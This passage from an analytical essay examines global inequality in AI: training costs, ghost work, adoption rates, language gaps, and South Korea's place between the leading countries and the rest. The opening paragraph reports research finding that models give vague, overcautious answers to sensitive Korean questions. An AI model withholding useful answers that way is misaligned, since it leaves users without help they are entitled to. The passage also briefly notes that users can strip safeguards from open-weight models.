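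Of Oh's recent work, *FINEST* (2026) comes closest to that kind of test. It examines how models answer sensitive questions in Korean. Models often give vague, overcautious answers to such questions. Oh and her co-authors sort the errors into content, logic and appropriateness, then use the resulting scores to have the model improve its answer. This reduced the share of sentences with appropriateness errors by up to 33%. The work covers a model's behavior as well as its knowledge, but only in Korean, which has far more digital text than Amharic or Hausa.

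## Global inequality in AI, as the report describes it

How well a model handles Amharic or Korean depends partly on who builds it, and most builders are in the United States and China. In the interim and 2025 editions, Bengio and the writing group treat this concentration as a separate risk, alongside job losses and environmental damage.

In the 2025 edition, Bengio and the writing group use the term "AI R&D divide" for the disparity in AI research and development between regions, which they attribute to unequal computing power, talent, money and infrastructure. The digital divide is older and broader. It is the gap between people and places that have access to information technology, especially the internet, and those that don't. Adoption is separate from both and concerns how many people use AI.

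A country can do well on one of these measures and badly on another. If half the adults in Kenya started using an American chatbot, Kenya's adoption rate would rise sharply, but the country would be no closer to building its own model.

### From the interim edition to 2025

Section 4.3.2 of the interim edition has the broader title "Global AI Divide". In it, Bengio and the writing group describe AI research as concentrated in Western countries and China, but much of their evidence concerns an imbalance between companies and universities. In 2022, industry produced 32 significant machine learning models, compared with three from academia. About 70% of people who earned AI doctorates at North American universities went into industry, up from 21% two decades earlier. OpenAI's systems reportedly cost $700,000 a day to run in April 2023, which would be too expensive for university researchers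 in rich and poor countries alike.

The interim edition also warns that, because a few companies dominate development, the systems people use worldwide may "primarily reflect the values, cultures and goals of large Western corporations". Section 2.3.2 of the 2025 edition does not include that sentence. It concentrates on low- and middle-income countries (LMICs) and their dependence on technology from elsewhere.

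### From high costs to dependence

The 2025 argument starts with the cost of training the most advanced models. According to Bengio and the writing group, that cost had grown two- to threefold a year for eight years and could pass $1 billion by 2027. A top chip, such as Nvidia's H100, cost $20,000 to $30,000 in November 2024, and developers typically used thousands or tens of thousands of them to train a leading model. At $25,000 each, 10,000 chips would cost $250 million, before the building, electricity and staff. This isn't the price of a single model, because a developer could use the chips again for later models or rent chips instead of buying them, but most low- and middle-income countries could not afford spending on this scale.

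Growth at that rate also makes it hard to catch up. If a leading model costs $100 million one year, its successor costs $200 million to $300 million the next, so a country that raised enough money for the first model would still be a generation behind.

Researchers who cannot train their own models usually adapt open-weight ones, which mostly come from countries with strong digital infrastructure. These models were trained on little text in non-Western languages, so they are likely to miss features such as tones, unfamiliar grammar and non-Latin scripts, which makes them less accurate. The same researchers often need partners in richer countries to get computing time or to publish at leading conferences. Some move abroad for study or work, which leaves fewer people at home who could build an alternative.

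The evidence for this chain is uneven. Chip prices and training costs are fairly well documented, but Bengio and the writing group describe the later effects mostly as things that "could" or "may" happen. They also acknowledge that the usual measures of research count papers in leading journals and conferences, all of which publish in English. Visa rules and travel costs keep some qualified researchers away from those conferences. The counts may therefore miss good work in LMICs, much as benchmark bias can hide a model's weaknesses.

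### Ghost work

Many people in low- and middle-income countries contribute to advanced AI through what Bengio and the writing group call "ghost work". This is the hidden labour that goes into a model, such as collecting and cleaning data, labelling images and rating a chatbot's answers. Large technology companies often outsource it to firms that hire workers in lower-wage countries.

The 2025 edition acknowledges that these jobs can be an opportunity. But they usually come with few protections, and the platforms move from country to country in search of cheaper labour. Some workers spend their days looking at violent or sexual material so that a model can learn to recognise it, and research has linked this exposure to post-traumatic stress disorder.

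Workers in low- and middle-income countries contribute to AI development through ghost work, which helps make the models useful but rarely leads to better jobs in the industry. Bengio and the writing group argued in the interim edition that ghost work could therefore widen the global divide in AI.

### Whether the divide is closing

The 2025 edition states that attempts to close the divide through cheaper access to computing power, training in AI skills, and the release of open models "have not been successful". But in the same summary, Bengio and the writing group write that these efforts need a lot of time and money, and that evidence on what works is lacking. They found no evidence that training programmes had led to significant new models, but that is a demanding test for programmes that may be only a few years old. The evidence supports a weaker conclusion, that nobody had yet shown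 any of these remedies to work.

The remedies also depend on one another, because a new data centre might stand idle without experts to use it, and experts have little reason to stay in a country without one. Basic infrastructure is another obstacle, since electricity grids and internet networks alone would cost a country like Nigeria billions of dollars.

Open-weight models are the best reason to be more hopeful. The 2026 edition describes rapid progress in distillation, training a smaller "student" model on the answers of a stronger "teacher". According to Bengio and colleagues, the Chinese company DeepSeek reportedly used this method to fine-tune one of its models for about $10,000, and other researchers have got good results from as few as 1,000 examples. A university in an LMIC could afford to fine-tune a model this way.

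Although adapting a good model has become much cheaper, building one of the best has become more expensive. The $10,000 for fine-tuning excludes DeepSeek's far more expensive initial training, and distillation requires an existing teacher model. Bengio and colleagues estimated that the computing for a leading training run cost about $500 million, and expected the next generation to cost $1 billion to $10 billion.

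Newer data in the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) show little sign of model development spreading beyond the two leading countries. The report is the first assessment by the panel, a body of 40 scientists and other experts that Bengio co-chairs with the journalist Maria Ressa.

| Location | Notable AI models, 2025 | Share of models | Share of computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters, 2025 |
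|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 59 | 55% | 75% |
| China | 35 | 33% | 15% |
| Rest of the world | 13 | 12% | 10% |

The American share of models is similar across editions of the report, but the figures don't form a proper trend because they cover different kinds of models. Bengio and the writing group put the share at 54% of large language and multimodal models for 2022 in the interim edition, and at 56% of notable general-purpose models for 2023 in the 2025 edition. The newest figure covers all notable AI models. These counts also ignore differences in model size. Even so, countries outside the United States and China, including all of Europe, produced only about one in eight notable models.

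### The case of South Korea

Income alone does not explain the divide. South Korea is a rich country with its own AI industry. Bengio and colleagues include EXAONE 4.0, from the Korean company LG, in their table of example language systems, alongside GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro. The United Nations panel names Korea among the countries developing open-weight models. But in the table above, Korea belongs to the "rest of the world", where every country except the two leaders shares 13 models and 10% of computing power.

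South Korea's language is also not English, and how much this matters depends on the test. GPT-4 answered BLEnD's questions about South Korea in Korean almost as well as those about the United States, but the Korean results of Choi and colleagues' red-teaming experiment are more worrying. Even a wealthy Korean company would have missed part of the risk if it had relied on translated tests.

In his foreword to the interim edition, Lee Jong-Ho, then South Korea's science minister, hoped for ways to reduce risk that would suit "both developed and developing countries." This division groups South Korea with the United States as a developed country, but a safety test in English covers American users much better than Korean ones.

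Kenya is much poorer than Korea, but a Kenyan clinician who works in English avoids part of the language problem. The United Nations panel cites studies in Kenya in which clinical AI support in English improved outcomes, while a similar tool in Rwanda had to translate to and from Kinyarwanda. China doesn't fit an account based on income either, since the World Bank still classified it as a middle-income country when the 2025 edition came out.

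A country's wealth still affects what it can do about the language problem. South Korea has companies that can train models on Korean text and researchers who can write Korean tests. Ethiopia has a harder version of the same problem and far fewer resources to deal with it.

### Who uses AI

The 2026 edition has a narrower scope and so has no section on the R&D divide, but it covers adoption in more detail. Bengio and colleagues report that at least 700 million people used leading AI systems every week. In some countries, including the United Arab Emirates and Singapore, more than half the population used AI, while across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America the share was probably below 10%.

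The country estimates come from Microsoft and rely largely on anonymised data from Windows users. Microsoft adjusted them for differences in computer ownership and for use on phones. In countries where most people go online by phone and few own a computer, the estimates depend heavily on this adjustment. They are good enough to distinguish Singapore from a country with very low use, but not to rank two countries at 7% and 9%.

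Countries with low AI adoption could miss out on economic growth. Bengio and colleagues cite an estimate that AI may add more than twice as much to growth in advanced economies as in low-income ones. Companies in rich countries might also automate services such as customer support instead of moving them abroad, which would remove a way that some poorer countries have developed their economies. However, about 40% of jobs in emerging economies are exposed to AI, compared with 60% in advanced economies. Workers in emerging economies may therefore face less disruption at first, but they also have fewer tasks that AI could speed up.

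The 2026 edition's strongest appeal for fairer access is in a foreword by Ashwini Vaishnaw, India's minister for electronics and information technology. India was about to host the next AI summit. Vaishnaw writes that for India and the Global South, AI safety is closely tied to inclusion and to whether institutions are ready. He calls for fair access to computing power and data, and for "responsible openness" of AI models. The foreword presents a government's position, not the edition's scientific findings.

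The openness he calls for also carries risks. Elsewhere in the edition, Bengio and colleagues write that open-weight models are especially useful to people with few resources, but that developers cannot recall them after release and users can remove their safeguards more easily. The United Nations panel adds that the Global South is more vulnerable to misuse because it is less able to limit the damage. The countries that could gain most from open models may therefore also be among the least protected against their misuse.

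### The UN panel's preliminary report

The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI released its *Preliminary Report* on 1 July 2026, five days before governments met in Geneva for the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, according to the report's web page. The panel's next annual report will inform a second meeting, in New York in May 2027. Several people who worked on the International AI Safety Report are on the panel, including senior advisers Teresa Ludermir and Bernhard Schölkopf. Juho Kim is the Korean member, and Oh is not on the panel.

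The United Nations panel's account of inequality goes further than the 2025 edition's. The panel argues that countries differ in their influence over how AI develops, as well as in their access to it. A country that depends on foreign models and cloud services may have ample access to AI but little say over its standards or safeguards. The panel cites a UN finding that 118 countries, mostly in the Global South, take no part in the major discussions on governing AI. Fewer than a third of developing countries have a national AI strategy.

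The panel also considers language central to the problem. People speak more than 7,000 languages, but developers optimise current models for only a small fraction of them. Tigrinya, for example, has 7 to 9 million speakers in Eritrea and northern Ethiopia, but machine translation into or out of it confused smallpox with syphilis and turned "intravenous antibiotics" into "intravenous insecticides". The panel concludes that AI is not ready for high-stakes uses unless developers have adapted and tested it for the relevant language and culture.

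According to the panel, recent studies indicate that the gaps between dominant and underrepresented languages "persist and are not narrowing". This is consistent with the progress of models such as Gemma 3, since a model can improve in Khmer and still perform worse in it than in English. But the panel gives no scores over time, so readers cannot tell how large the remaining gap is or whether it is the same for knowledge as for safety.

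The panel cites an estimate that over 1,000 languages already have the social, digital and data foundations for meaningful inclusion in AI. It recommends targeted investment, public datasets and new benchmarks, which would cost far less than competing to build the largest models. A benchmark like BLEnD can draw on a handful of local people, though a thorough safety test would need many more. With local tests, a country could find out where a foreign model fails, but it would often still depend on the developer to fix the problems.
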